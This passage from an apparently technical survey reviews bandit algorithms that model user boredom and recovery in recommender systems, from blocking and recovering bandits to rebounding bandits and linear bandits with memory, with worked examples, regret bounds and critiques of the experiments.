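where f is the share of enjoyment lost to a recent play. It shrinks, or at least doesn't grow, as the gap lengthens, and it is the same function for every genre. The curve doesn't have to be concave.

Their algorithm ranks the genres by baseline reward, plays the top m as a repeating playlist, and looks for the m with the highest average reward. Suppose four genres have baselines of 10, 8, 5 and 1, and a genre loses half its reward if it was last played one round ago, a quarter if it was two rounds ago, and nothing after a longer gap. Playlists of one, two, three and four genres then average 5, 6.75, 7.67 and 6 per round. The third genre is worth including, although its baseline is only half the first's, because it gives the other two time to recover fully. Adding the fourth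 lowers the average because it takes up a quarter of the rounds without helping the others recover any further.

If the greedy policy plays r different genres before its first repeat, the best playlist is guaranteed to earn at least 1 − f(r) of the best possible total. In the example r is 2, so the guaranteed share is 75 per cent. But if a genre loses nearly all its appeal after one play and the greedy policy would still repeat it at once, the guaranteed share is close to zero. The playlist also repeats every genre equally often, so a favourite gets no more airtime than any other.

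While learning, the algorithm has to play each playlist several times in a row. It discards the rewards from the first pass because they still depend on what the listener heard before. Its regret against the best playlist grows roughly as √(KT), and it changes playlist only about K log log T times over T rounds. A service could accept so few changes even if each one annoyed its users.

### Planning several choices at once

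A *lookahead policy* plans the next w choices together to maximise their total reward. With w = 1 it is the greedy policy, and with w = T it plans the entire horizon. *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) presents lookahead learning algorithms for recovery curves of almost any shape. The curve for a television series, for example, might rise and then fall because viewers lose interest if they leave it too long.

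The algorithms learn these curves with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves in which similar gaps tend to have similar rewards. A rating after five rounds of rest therefore also helps estimate the reward after four or six. Every w rounds, the algorithm estimates the total reward of each possible sequence of w arms. It then chooses one by UCB or Thompson sampling, plays it to the end and updates the curves.

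*Lookahead regret* is the matching yardstick. For each block b of w rounds, it compares the expected reward M_b of the sequence that the algorithm played with the reward M*_b of the best sequence from the same starting point:

$$R^{(w)}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b}\left(M^*_b - M_b\right)\right].$$

The benchmark starts from the same point as the algorithm, so if the algorithm has already recommended the user's favourites too often, the benchmark also starts with a user who is tired of them. An algorithm can therefore have low regret over short blocks and still give poor results over a year.

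The favourite song from the first section shows how much the choice of w matters. Its reward is 10 after two rounds of rest, 5 after one and 0 after none, while background music always gives 4. Once the favourite has been played, a policy that looks two rounds ahead compares music followed by the favourite, which gives 4 + 5 = 9, with two rounds of music, which gives 8. It therefore returns to the favourite too early every time and averages 4.5 per round, no better than the greedy policy. A policy that looks three rounds ahead chooses two rounds of music and then the favourite, for a total of 18, and repeating this gives the best average of 6 per round.

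Pike-Burke and Grünewälder prove that planning comes close to the best periodic policy if the plans are very long. If arms need 30 rounds to recover and the best policy repeats every 30 rounds, a lookahead of 60 rounds guarantees about half of the best total reward, and one of 120 rounds guarantees about three quarters. With ten arms, a 60-round lookahead has to choose among 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. For practical use, they suggest looking just far enough ahead to reach the nearest peak of each arm's recovery curve.

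Longer plans also slow learning, because when an arm appears more than once in a plan, the algorithm can't use the first result to reconsider the later appearances. For common types of curve, regret grows roughly as √(KwT).

The search is easier than the number of sequences suggests, because the algorithm can first extend the sequences with the highest possible totals and ignore the rest. In a simulation with 30 arms and plans of four rounds, it found the best plan after examining about 5,000 of the 810,000 possibilities. In a separate comparison over 1,000 rounds, the algorithms earned about 462 points, against 446 for an earlier method and 243 for a version of UCB that treated every combination of arm and gap as a separate arm. That comparison used w = 1 throughout, so it supports learning the curves with Gaussian processes but doesn't test the value of planning ahead.

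### Any curve that rises with rest

Simchi-Levi and colleagues assume only that more rest never lowers an arm's reward. Without concavity, the greedy policy loses its guarantee. In their counterexample, one arm always gives a reward just under 1, while the other gives exactly 1 if repeated immediately and a very large reward, say 100, after any rest. The greedy policy repeats the second arm forever and averages 1 per round, although alternating would average about 50. A song that is just bearable on repeat but wonderful once a day has this kind of reward curve.

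They use *purely periodic policies* instead, which give each arm a fixed period and a starting round. These periods often clash. Arms with periods of 2 and 3 will eventually fall due in the same round, while arms with periods of 2 and 4 can be scheduled together. When only one item can appear per round, the method therefore rounds every ideal period up to a power of two. This can nearly double an arm's period and lose up to half its reward. The rounded periods may still need two parallel schedules, and the algorithm can keep only the better one, so it may lose up to half of the remaining reward. The method therefore guarantees at least a quarter of the best possible total reward.

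It improves when the recommender shows several items at once. Simchi-Levi and colleagues describe a live-streaming host who promotes about 50 of 500 products per session. Their formula gives 77 per cent for 50 items.

Papadigenopoulos and colleagues raised the guarantee for a single item per round from 25 to 63 per cent under practically the same assumptions. They start from a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Write p_i(τ) for the reward of arm i at gap τ, and x_{i,τ} for the share of rounds in which the algorithm plays arm i at that gap. The program is

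$$\max \sum_{i,\tau} p_i(\tau)\,x_{i,\tau} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,\tau} x_{i,\tau} \le 1, \qquad \sum_{\tau} \tau\,x_{i,\tau} \le 1 \ \text{ for each } i.$$

The first constraint allows one play per round. The second is needed because a play at gap τ uses up τ rounds of that arm's time. In the favourite-song example, the solution is to play the song every third round and background music in the other two, which again gives 6 per round.

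In general, the solution gives every arm, with at most one exception, a single ideal period. The algorithm draws a random starting round for each arm and makes it due once per period. If several arms are due together, it plays the best one and the others wait until they are next due. Each arm therefore rests at least as long as the program specifies, and an arm that is passed over has recovered further by the time it is played. The only real loss comes from rounds in which no arm is due. Because the starting rounds are random, these gaps and collisions reduce the reward by at most 37 per cent on average. With ten items per round, the guarantee is 87 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the earlier method.

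To learn unknown curves, the algorithm first samples every arm at every gap and then commits to a schedule. Its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), but regret is measured against 63 per cent of the best total, so an algorithm with zero regret could still miss more than a third of the available reward. The paper contains no experiments.

### Several plays in a row

In all these models an arm's reward depends only on the gap since its last play, so the second play in a row and the tenth earn the same. In *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2021) distinguish them by also counting consecutive plays. An arm's state is +3 if it has rested for three rounds and −3 if the algorithm has just played it three times in a row. The reward can only fall or stay level during a run of plays, but it may follow any pattern during a rest,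 including a periodic one. The model can therefore represent a song whose appeal rises and falls on a regular cycle.

The best policy is again hard to compute, but repeating a fixed block of choices comes close to it. With K arms and a block of d rounds, the average loss per round is at most (K + 2)/d. For five genres and a block of 100 rounds, this bound is 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learning algorithm's regret against the best policy is of order KT^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the algorithm has to solve an integer program to find each block, and this may take impractically long.

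In *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions*, Foussoul, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found an efficient method for when rest never lowers an arm's reward. It gives each arm a repeating pattern of a rest followed by a run of plays, such as five rounds off and three on, and combines the patterns by choosing their starting points at random. When one arm is played per round, the method guarantees nearly 63 per cent of the best possible total reward. They conjecture that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of that total if rest can lower rewards.

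The table compares the models for one arm per round.

| Work | Recovery curve | Planning method | Guarantee if curves are known | Regret while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Nothing, then full reward after a fixed delay | Greedy | 63% of the best total | log T, against greedy |
| Kleinberg and Immorlica | Rising and concave | Best frequency for each arm | As close to 100% as desired, at a steep computing cost | √T, against the near-best plan |
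| Pike-Burke and Grünewälder | Almost any smooth shape | Lookahead over w rounds | Approaches the best periodic policy as w grows | √(KwT), against lookahead |
| Cella and Cesa-Bianchi | Same proportional loss for all arms, own recovery times | Cycle through the top m arms | Depends on the curve | √(KT), against the best cycle |
| Simchi-Levi and colleagues | Any that never falls | Fixed period for each arm | 25% | √T, against 25% of a ceiling on the best total |
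| Papadigenopoulos and colleagues | Any that never falls | Fixed periods, random starts | 63% | T^(2/3), against 63% of the best total |
| Laforgue and colleagues | Any during rest, never rising during a run | Repeated block of d rounds | Within (K + 2)/d per round | KT^(3/4), against the best policy |
| Foussoul and colleagues | Never falls with rest or rises during a run | Rest-and-run patterns | Nearly 63% | Grows more slowly than T, against their own plan |

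The guarantees concern worst cases, so a method with a lower guaranteed percentage may do better on a particular service. More importantly, they hold only if people recover as the model assumes, and some of the evidence from music suggests that people don't. Deezer's listeners rarely skipped a song they had just heard, and their willingness to hear it again grew until about the tenth play. None of these models can represent liking that grows with the number of plays.

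These models also discard past plays too quickly. Even in the model of Laforgue and colleagues, a listener who hears a song ten times and then a different song ends up in the same state as one who heard the first song only once before the switch. Models in which satiation accumulates over many exposures avoid this problem but require a more complicated state.

### Learning how much rest each user needs

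Recovery curves take a long time to learn, because testing a user's response after a gap of 30 rounds means waiting 30 rounds. Trying every gap from 1 to 30 once takes 465 rounds for one arm. Zvi and Kaminka (2026), in *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, simplify the task by reducing each curve to a threshold. Their work concerns ElliQ, a commercial home robot that suggests about 150 activities to older people, from games and conversations to health check-ins. ElliQ can keep making suggestions until the user refuses one, which ends the session. The aim is to make sessions longer.

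Zvi and Kaminka distinguish two kinds of constraint. A *spacing constraint* requires a minimum time between suggestions of the same activity, such as two days. A *capping constraint* limits how many times an activity may be suggested within a period, such as three times in two days. Both count suggestions whether or not the user accepted them. The algorithm measures time in sessions.

The user model has two parameters for each activity, a boredom threshold t and a preference q. With spacing, a user whose threshold is 3 always refuses an activity suggested within the last three sessions, and otherwise accepts it with probability q. The spacing version is close to a blocking bandit in which the delays are unknown and differ between users. With capping, the threshold applies to the number of recent sessions without the activity.

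The algorithm learns in two stages. For each activity, it starts with a range of possible thresholds, from 0 to 14 sessions in most of the experiments, and narrows it as in a binary search. Because a refusal may mean either boredom or lack of interest, it tries a given gap several times before adjusting the range, five times in the simpler version. If the user refuses all five times, it raises the lower end of the range to that gap, and if the user accepts at least once, it lowers the upper end. Once the two ends are one session apart, the activity moves to the second stage, where a standard bandit, either UCB or Thompson sampling, learns how much the user likes it and never suggests it before the threshold has passed.

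Five tries can be too few to identify boredom reliably. A user who accepts an activity 20 per cent of the time when not bored will refuse it five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about one third, and the algorithm will wrongly classify this as boredom. For an activity that the user accepts half the time, the risk is 3 per cent. The errors therefore mostly affect activities that add little to a session. A more careful version uses statistical confidence bounds. With capping, it cut the average error in the threshold from 1.0 session to 0.35 but did not make sessions longer.

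Zvi and Kaminka tested the method on 117 simulated users and 42 activities, with preferences taken from ElliQ's records. With Thompson sampling, the average number of accepted suggestions per session rose from 2.49 to 4.58 under spacing and from 5.22 to 7.08 under capping. With UCB, it rose from 2.08 to 4.33 under spacing and from 4.34 to 6.70 under capping. The gains were larger with 149 activities.

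The simulated users obeyed exactly the rule that the algorithm assumes, a weakness common to simulators with built-in boredom, and most of their thresholds were random rather than measured. The results show that the algorithm can find thresholds where they exist, but not how much is gained by giving each user their own threshold, because the competing algorithms had no limits between sessions. A single sensible limit for everyone might have produced much of the gain.

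These session lengths also come from the last 500 of 3,000 sessions, after the search for thresholds had ended. The search took between 562 and 1,475 sessions on average, depending on the type of limit and the version of the algorithm. At two sessions a day, a rate Zvi and Kaminka use as an illustration, it would take nine months to two years. In their test with the company's real limits, two days count as 24 sessions, and at that rate the search would take about seven weeks to four months. A user's tolerance for repetition could easily change in that time.

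For one simulated user, the search took 519 sessions. It took 416 when the algorithm gave priority to activities the user seemed to like, and 299 when it also started with a narrower range for each threshold. But the researchers had centred those ranges on the true thresholds, which a real service wouldn't know.

ElliQ's makers also tried a bandit with 34 real users. It was a simple form of UCB that followed the company's existing limits, which are the same for all users, instead of learning thresholds. The acceptance rate was 61 per cent after two weeks and 68.9 per cent after eight, against 64.7 per cent for the company's usual rule-based method. Zvi and Kaminka read this as evidence that boredom is a key factor in acceptance.

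The trial can't support that conclusion, because the rule-based method used the same limits. The difference between 68.9 and 64.7 per cent must come from something else, most likely the bandit's growing knowledge of what each user enjoys. The rise over six weeks fits that explanation, though users may also have grown used to the robot. To measure the effect of the limits, the company would have to switch them off for a randomly chosen group of users and keep the rest of the system the same.

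## Rewards that depend on accumulated exposure

Models based on the time since the last play ignore most of a user's earlier exposure. Two other bandit models keep a running total of past exposure, in which older plays count for less. One adds up the plays in a fixed number of recent rounds. The other tracks a satiation level that rises with each play and falls between plays.

### A weighted count of recent plays

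Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018), in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, measure exposure with a *recency function*. Each play of an arm in the last w rounds adds 1/τ to that arm's recency, where τ is the number of rounds since the play:

$$\rho(a) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{w} \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_{t-\tau} = a]}{\tau}.$$

The term in bold is 1 if the algorithm played arm a τ rounds ago and 0 otherwise. With a ten-round window, a song that played once, two rounds ago, has a recency of 0.5. If it also played in each of the eight rounds before that, its recency is 1.93, although its last play was still two rounds ago.

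*Show Me the Money* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) had already used a similar sum for online shopping. Its model adds up past recommendations of all products in the same class, so recommending one smartphone makes the next less appealing. It then multiplies the chance of a purchase by β raised to the power of this sum, where β is between 0 and 1. If a shop recommended one phone yesterday and another the day before, the first counts as 1 and the second as 1/2, which gives a sum of 1.5. With β = 0.5, the chance that the customer buys a phone today is about 35 per cent of what it would be without those recommendations.

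In this formula repetition can only do harm. Warlop and colleagues count each arm separately, but let the data determine the shape of the response. The expected reward of an arm is a polynomial in its recency,

$$r(a) = \theta_{a,0} + \theta_{a,1}\,\rho + \theta_{a,2}\,\rho^2 + \dots + \theta_{a,d}\,\rho^d,$$

where θ_{a,0} is the reward of the arm when it is fresh. With d = 1 the reward changes at a constant rate as exposure grows. With d = 2 or more it can rise at first and then fall.

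### What film ratings suggest

To test the model, Warlop and colleagues used 100,000 ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They sorted each user's ratings by time, computed the recency of the genre at every rating, and averaged the ratings at each value of recency. For comedy, action and thrillers, the average fell steadily as recency rose. For drama, it first rose and then fell, perhaps because people needed to watch a few dramas before they came to like the genre.

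The table gives R², the share of the variation that the fitted curve accounts for, with a window of ten ratings.

| Genre | Straight line (d = 1) | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Comedy | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Drama | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Thriller | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

A straight line explains none of the variation in drama ratings because the rise and the fall cancel out. The high R² values for the other curves are less impressive than they look, because they almost certainly measure the fit to average ratings. A genre's recency could hardly explain 90 per cent of the differences between individual ratings. R² also never falls when a curve gains another term, and the paper doesn't test the curves on ratings that weren't used to fit them.

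A more serious problem is that MovieLens records when people submit a rating, not when they watch the film. Someone who rates 20 films from memory in one evening has a high recency for several genres without having watched anything that evening. If people rate their favourites first, later ratings in a run will be lower even if they aren't bored. Warlop and colleagues acknowledge the timestamp problem but argue that earlier choices may still influence later ratings.

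The rise for drama may also be a selection effect, because people who rate several dramas close together probably like drama. But selection should also raise other genres' ratings at high recency, so it can't explain why those fell. Deezer's 2025 data on repeated songs, which record actual listening, show the same rise and fall as drama. The data cover single songs rather than genres, so they support the shape of the curve more than its application to film genres.

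### How LinUCRL learns and plans

If the algorithm knew the polynomials, it could treat the last w plays as the state of a Markov decision process. The transitions are simple, because each new play enters the list and the oldest drops out. Only the rewards are unknown. LinUCRL, the learning algorithm that Warlop and colleagues propose, works in episodes:

1. For each arm, it estimates the coefficients of the polynomial by least squares from all of that arm's past rewards, with a small penalty on large coefficients.
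2. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to every estimated reward, as UCB does. The bonus is largest at levels of recency where it has seen little of the arm.
3. It computes the best long-run policy for these optimistic rewards. Starting with a value of zero for every possible history, it repeatedly replaces that value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the value of the history that would follow.
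4. It follows this policy until it has doubled the number of plays of some arm, and then starts a new episode with better estimates.

The third step allows the algorithm to play a weaker arm now so that a stronger one can recover. *LinUCB*, a standard contextual bandit, can learn the same curves, but it picks the arm with the highest optimistic reward estimate in the current round, without accounting for how that choice affects later rounds.

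LinUCRL is a specialised version of UCRL, which learns in Markov decision processes of any kind and treats every history as a separate case. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, UCRL's regret against the best policy can reach wK^w√(KT), because there are K^w histories. LinUCRL's is at most about

$$Kw + (d+1)\sqrt{KT}.$$

With ten genres, a window of five rounds and d = 5, the factor in front of √(KT) falls from 500,000 to 6. LinUCRL learns faster because histories with the same recency have the same expected reward, and even those with different recencies help to fit the same curve. The term Kw accounts for the loss from changing plans, since the algorithm may need up to w rounds to bring the recent history into line with the new plan.

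The planning step is still slow. With ten genres, a window of five rounds has 100,000 possible histories, and a window of ten rounds has ten billion. One of the NIPS reviewers (2018) noted that the running time grows exponentially with the window, even though the window hardly affects the regret. Zvi and Kaminka give the same reason for learning thresholds instead. They add that a session with several recommendations fills the window sooner. On a music service, five songs last about 20 minutes, so a five-round window can't represent boredom that lasts for days.

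### When planning ahead pays off

Warlop and colleagues tested LinUCRL on two simulators because logged data don't show how users would have responded to a different sequence of recommendations. The first simulator had ten film genres, a window of five rounds and reward curves based on MovieLens. They chose the starting level of each curve themselves to create interesting dynamics.

The second simulator used 15 days of ad-click data from the advertising company Criteo, about 350 million records. Its two arms, A and B, were whole recommendation strategies, and every user had seen both. The researchers estimated the click rates of A and B directly for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of the last ten displays, without assuming a polynomial. This simulator was a harder test for LinUCRL because LinUCRL's polynomial model was wrong for it.

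An *oracle* in the table is given the true rewards and doesn't have to learn them. The MovieLens figures are average ratings at the end of 2,000 rounds. The Criteo figures are increases in click rate over strategy A alone, and for the learning algorithms they cover the last rounds.

| Policy | MovieLens simulator | Criteo simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy B alone | – | +46.0% |
| UCRL | 3.327 | +46.0% |
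| LinUCB | 3.430 | – |
| Greedy oracle | 3.536 | +61.3% |
| LinUCRL | 3.540 | +75.8% |
| Optimal policy | 3.555 | +95.2% |

On MovieLens, perfect planning adds only 0.019 points to the greedy oracle's average rating, or about half a per cent. LinUCRL beats LinUCB by 0.11 points, nearly six times as much, so most of that lead must come from better learning rather than planning. On Criteo, the optimal policy gets 21 per cent more clicks than the greedy oracle. LinUCRL also beats the greedy oracle there, even though it has to learn the click rates.

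The number of alternatives probably explains much of the difference. With ten genres and a memory of five rounds, at least five genres are always fully rested. Nine of the ten have fresh ratings between 3.1 and 3.54, so the greedy policy can nearly always find a rested genre almost as good as the favourite. It therefore creates variety without planning for it. The Criteo simulator has only two arms and a memory twice as long. The only way to rest one arm is to keep playing the other, and a policy that switches back too early loses the benefit of resting it.

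The paper isolates this effect with another pair of arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 when fresh, which drops by 2 per unit of recency, while arm 2 gives 0.5 and drops by only 0.01. With a window of ten rounds, the greedy policy returns to arm 1 after alternating gaps of four and seven rounds and averages about 0.50 per round. The best policy waits for a gap of eleven rounds, when arm 1 is completely fresh again, and averages 0.52. If both arms tire users at similar, moderate rates, the greedy policy alternates between them and does almost as well as the best policy.

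The size of the Criteo gains is doubtful. The simulator has 2,048 separate click rates, and some will be too high by chance, particularly after sequences that few users saw. An optimal policy favours the highest rates, so these errors inflate its results. Warlop and colleagues also describe Criteo's system as already heavily optimised, which is hard to reconcile with one strategy getting 46 per cent more clicks than the other. They didn't test the learned policy on live users.

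### Satiation as a stock that drains

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, removed the fixed window. Each arm has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and changes from round to round by the rule

$$s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}) + z_{t-1},$$

where u is 1 if the algorithm played the arm in that round and 0 otherwise, and z is random noise that begins after the first play. The *retention factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, is the share of satiation that survives to the next round. It is unrelated to the discount factor that has the same symbol. If the algorithm plays the arm in round t, the reward is

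$$\mu_t = b - \lambda s_t,$$

where b is the arm's base reward and λ sets how strongly satiation reduces it.

McAlister's inventory of soft-drink attributes works much like satiation in a rebounding bandit, except that it has an ideal level, below which more consumption adds to enjoyment. In a rebounding bandit, a play can only reduce the enjoyment of later ones, so the model can't represent the drama curve or the growing appeal of a new song.

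Unlike the recency function, a rebounding bandit lets each arm recover at its own rate. Someone might happily eat tacos on consecutive days but need a longer break after a steakhouse. Warlop and colleagues give a play from τ rounds ago the weight 1/τ, whatever the arm. In a rebounding bandit the weight is γ^τ, and each arm has its own γ. A play ten rounds ago has a weight of about 0.1 if γ is 0.8, but only 0.001 if γ is 0.5.

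Consider two identical arms, A and B, with b = 1, λ = 1, γ = 0.5 and no noise. If the algorithm plays A four times, A's satiation rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the rewards fall from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If it alternates between A and B, each arm has a round to recover between plays, so its satiation is only 0.25 at its second play. The table compares these two sequences with one that plays each arm twice in a row.

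| Sequence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| A, A, B, B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| A, B, A, B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.5 |

The last two sequences contain the same plays, so the difference of 0.5 comes entirely from the order. The comics experiment likewise compared rotation with blocks to isolate the effect of order.

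### Why rotation is best for identical arms

Leqi and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal over any number of rounds if all arms have the same b, λ and γ and their satiation has no noise. In this case the greedy policy plays the arms in rotation, because the arm with the highest reward is always the one that has rested longest.

The table already contains the idea behind this result. Two plays of the same arm k rounds apart reduce the total reward by λγ^k, because the earlier play has faded by that factor when the later one takes place. The total over T rounds is therefore

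$$Tb - \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} \gamma^{k},$$

where the sum covers every pair of plays of the same arm. In A, B, A, B there are two such pairs, each two rounds apart, and they cost 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. In A, A, B, B the pairs are next to each other and cost 2 × 0.5 = 1. The best policy keeps plays of the same arm as far apart as possible, and rotation does this.

The proof assumes that a non-greedy policy is optimal. After the last round in which this policy doesn't play the least satiated arm, it plays that arm in the next round. Swapping these two plays increases the reward over the two rounds. In the sequence A, A, B, for example, the second A earns 0.5 when B would have earned 1. Swapping the last two plays gives A, B, A and raises the total from 2.5 to 2.75.

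The swap also changes the satiation of both arms in later rounds. Leqi and colleagues show that the new policy can avoid any later loss, either by keeping the rest of the old schedule or by exchanging the two arms in it. The original policy therefore wasn't optimal.

When all arms are identical, rotation is best for every value of γ and λ, so a service doesn't need to know how quickly its users get bored. But users rarely like all genres equally, and much of a full rotation then goes to genres they like less, as in the comics experiment.

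### Unequal arms

When arms differ, the greedy policy may repeat a favourite for too long. In an example from the paper, arm 2's base reward exceeds arm 1's by just enough that arm 2 is still no worse after T − 1 plays in a row. Take T = 3, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1 for both arms. If arm 1's base reward is 1, then arm 2's is 1.75. The greedy policy plays arm 2 twice, earning 1.75 and 1.25. In the third round either arm gives 1, so the total is 4. The sequence 2, 1, 2 earns 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25.

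The greedy policy gains 0.25 in the second round by taking a reward of 1.25 instead of 1, but it loses 0.5 in the third, because resting arm 2 for a round would have raised its reward from 1 to 1.5. In the paper's version of the example, the total loss stays below γ for any horizon, because the greedy policy and the better one differ only in the last two rounds. This bound might suggest that planning matters little.

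Over many rounds, though, the same mistake can lose a lot of reward. Suppose arm 2 has a base reward of 2, with everything else unchanged. With constant repetition, its satiation approaches γ/(1 − γ) = 1, so its reward falls towards 1 but never reaches it. The greedy policy therefore never plays arm 1 and averages about 1 per round. The cycle 2, 2, 1 averages 1.24, nearly a quarter more. Simple alternation averages only 1.17 because it plays the weaker arm too often. The best amount of variety thus depends on how much better the favourite is and how quickly repetition reduces its reward.

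Finding the best sequence takes a great deal of computation, so Leqi and colleagues use a lookahead policy. They prove that with known parameters and no noise, planning w rounds at a time loses at most about

$$\frac{\lambda\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \frac{1}{w}$$

per round compared with the best sequence. For arms that differ, γ and λ stand for their highest values. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, plans of ten rounds lose at most 0.2 per round. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 9, which is useless on this scale. Slow recovery therefore calls for much longer plans.

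In simulations with five arms, commercial software took 1,610 seconds to find the best sequence for 30 rounds. Policies that looked between 1 and 15 rounds ahead took under 2 seconds and earned similar total rewards. For 100 rounds, the software hadn't proved its solution optimal after 24 hours, and had shown only that the best possible total was at most 13 per cent higher. The lookahead policies took less than 40 seconds.

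### Explore-Estimate-Plan

The values of b, λ and γ are unknown in advance, and a recommender can observe satiation only by playing the arm. Leqi and colleagues propose an algorithm, *Explore-Estimate-Plan*, that first learns the parameters and then uses them.

In the exploration phase, the algorithm plays each arm many times in a row, for about T^(2/3) rounds in total. The first play reveals the base reward, because satiation is still zero. From then on, the drop x from that first reward measures λs. In successive plays, these drops follow

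$$x_{j+1} = \gamma x_j + \lambda\gamma + \text{noise}.$$

This is a straight line with slope γ and intercept λγ, so the algorithm can estimate both by ordinary least squares. It then divides the intercept by the slope to get λ. In the four-round example, the rewards 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give drops of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Each drop is half the previous one plus 0.5, so both γ and λγ are 0.5, and λ is 1.

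In the planning phase, the algorithm applies a lookahead policy to the estimated parameters and makes a new plan every w rounds. It doesn't update its estimates again, even if the user's responses contradict them.

The regret against the corresponding lookahead benchmark grows roughly as √K T^(2/3). Exploration lasts T^(2/3) rounds and can add a fixed amount of regret in each. It provides T^(2/3)/K observations per arm, so the estimates have an error of about √K/T^(1/3). Planning with that error for up to T rounds adds regret of about √K T^(2/3). More exploration would reduce the regret from planning but increase the regret from exploration. In simulations with horizons of 60 to 400 rounds, regret grew at close to the predicted rate.

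LinUCRL's regret grows only as √T, but its task is easier because it assumes that the influence of a play fades as 1/τ. It can therefore calculate the recency of every arm at any time and keep learning while it earns rewards. Explore-Estimate-Plan must estimate how fast satiation fades, and its estimation method needs evenly spaced plays. Leqi and colleagues leave open whether another method could do better.

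The algorithm has to bore users deliberately during exploration to measure their boredom. With T = 1,000 and ten arms, exploration lasts 100 rounds and plays each arm ten times in a row. If the arms are identical, with b = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, ten plays in a row earn about 2 points, so the whole phase earns about 20. Rotating the arms would have earned almost 100 over the same rounds. In the regret bound, this loss is temporary, but only because users in the model can't leave.

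In an appendix, Leqi and colleagues show that the algorithm can explore with less repetition by playing an arm at any fixed interval m, and that regret still grows as T^(2/3). For instance, it can rotate through all the arms. The slope of the line is then γ^m, and the algorithm takes the mth root to recover γ.

The estimate of γ becomes much less precise as the rotation includes more arms. The bound on its error is the error in the slope divided by γ^(m−1), where m is the number of arms. With γ = 0.5, the bound is twice the slope error when alternating between two arms and 512 times the slope error when rotating through ten. In a ten-arm rotation, satiation has almost disappeared by the time an arm is played again, so little is left to measure. Exploring the arms in pairs, which the paper also mentions, seems a reasonable compromise.

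The method also assumes that ratings are more exact than they are in practice. In the model, satiation fluctuates at random, but each reward reveals its current level without error. Real ratings also vary for reasons other than satiation. If the first comic in a genre happened to be unusually good, the algorithm would set the base reward too high and treat every later rating as a sign of boredom. Averaging over several fresh plays would help, but each requires a long rest from the genre first.

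### Boredom that spreads to similar items

In both models, playing one arm affects how much the user enjoys the others only by giving them time to recover. Leqi and colleagues mention this as a limitation, since someone who is sick of one pizzeria will probably avoid another one too. That pattern fits the psychologists' findings on similar foods.

Mussi, Gatti and Restelli (2024), in *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, connect related arms in a graph, so that playing one arm also changes the rewards of the arms linked to it. Each play changes every arm's reward if all arms are linked, but only the played arm's reward if none are. They study rewards that only rise or only fall with the number of these changes, so an arm whose reward has fallen never recovers.

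In *Linear Bandits with Memory* (2023), Clerici and colleagues describe each item by a list of features, such as how much comedy and drama a film contains. The user's tastes form a similar list θ, and the reward of a fresh item x is the product of the matching features and tastes, added together. The items x₁ to x_m that the algorithm showed in the last m rounds change these tastes through a *memory matrix*,

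$$A = \left(I + \sum_{s=1}^{m} x_s x_s^{\top}\right)^{p},$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves tastes unchanged. The reward becomes the product of x and Aθ. A negative exponent p represents satiation and a positive one represents growing interest, while p = 0 gives fixed rewards.

Suppose a user likes comedy and drama equally, with θ = (1, 1), and p = −1. A pure comedy has the features (1, 0), a pure drama (0, 1) and a mixed film (0.6, 0.8). Before the user has watched anything, their rewards are 1, 1 and 1.4. After one pure comedy, the user's taste for comedy falls by half, which lowers each film's reward in proportion to its comedy feature. Another comedy now earns 0.5 and the mixed film 1.1, while the drama still earns 1. After two comedies, the mixed film earns no more than the drama.

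In this model, the greedy policy can lose a fixed amount of reward per round even when it is given the user's exact tastes, so its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Clerici and colleagues prove this for both satiation and growing interest. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (Ann, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to rewards such as clicks and bounded ratings, which don't rise linearly with the user's interest.

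Clerici and colleagues' algorithm learns the user's tastes by choosing a block of items, showing all of it and only then updating its estimates. They proved that its regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4). Ann and colleagues kept the algorithm but analysed each block as a single decision, and found that the true rate is about √T. For a million rounds, this lowers the bound from about 32,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and other factors.

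Liu and Jia (2026), in *Bellman-Centric Learning*, return to an approach much like LinUCRL's. Their algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated rewards, plans based on the last M choices, and replans only after learning much more. In earlier regret bounds for this model, a longer memory multiplied the √T term. In their bound, it only adds a separate log T term, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. LinUCRL's bound already had this form for arms that don't affect one another.

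Liu and Jia also allow almost any memory matrix, including one that depends on the order of past items. The original matrix gives the last m items equal weight and earlier items none, which is a crude model of recovery. It also has a single exponent, so it can't represent a taste that first grows and then fades.

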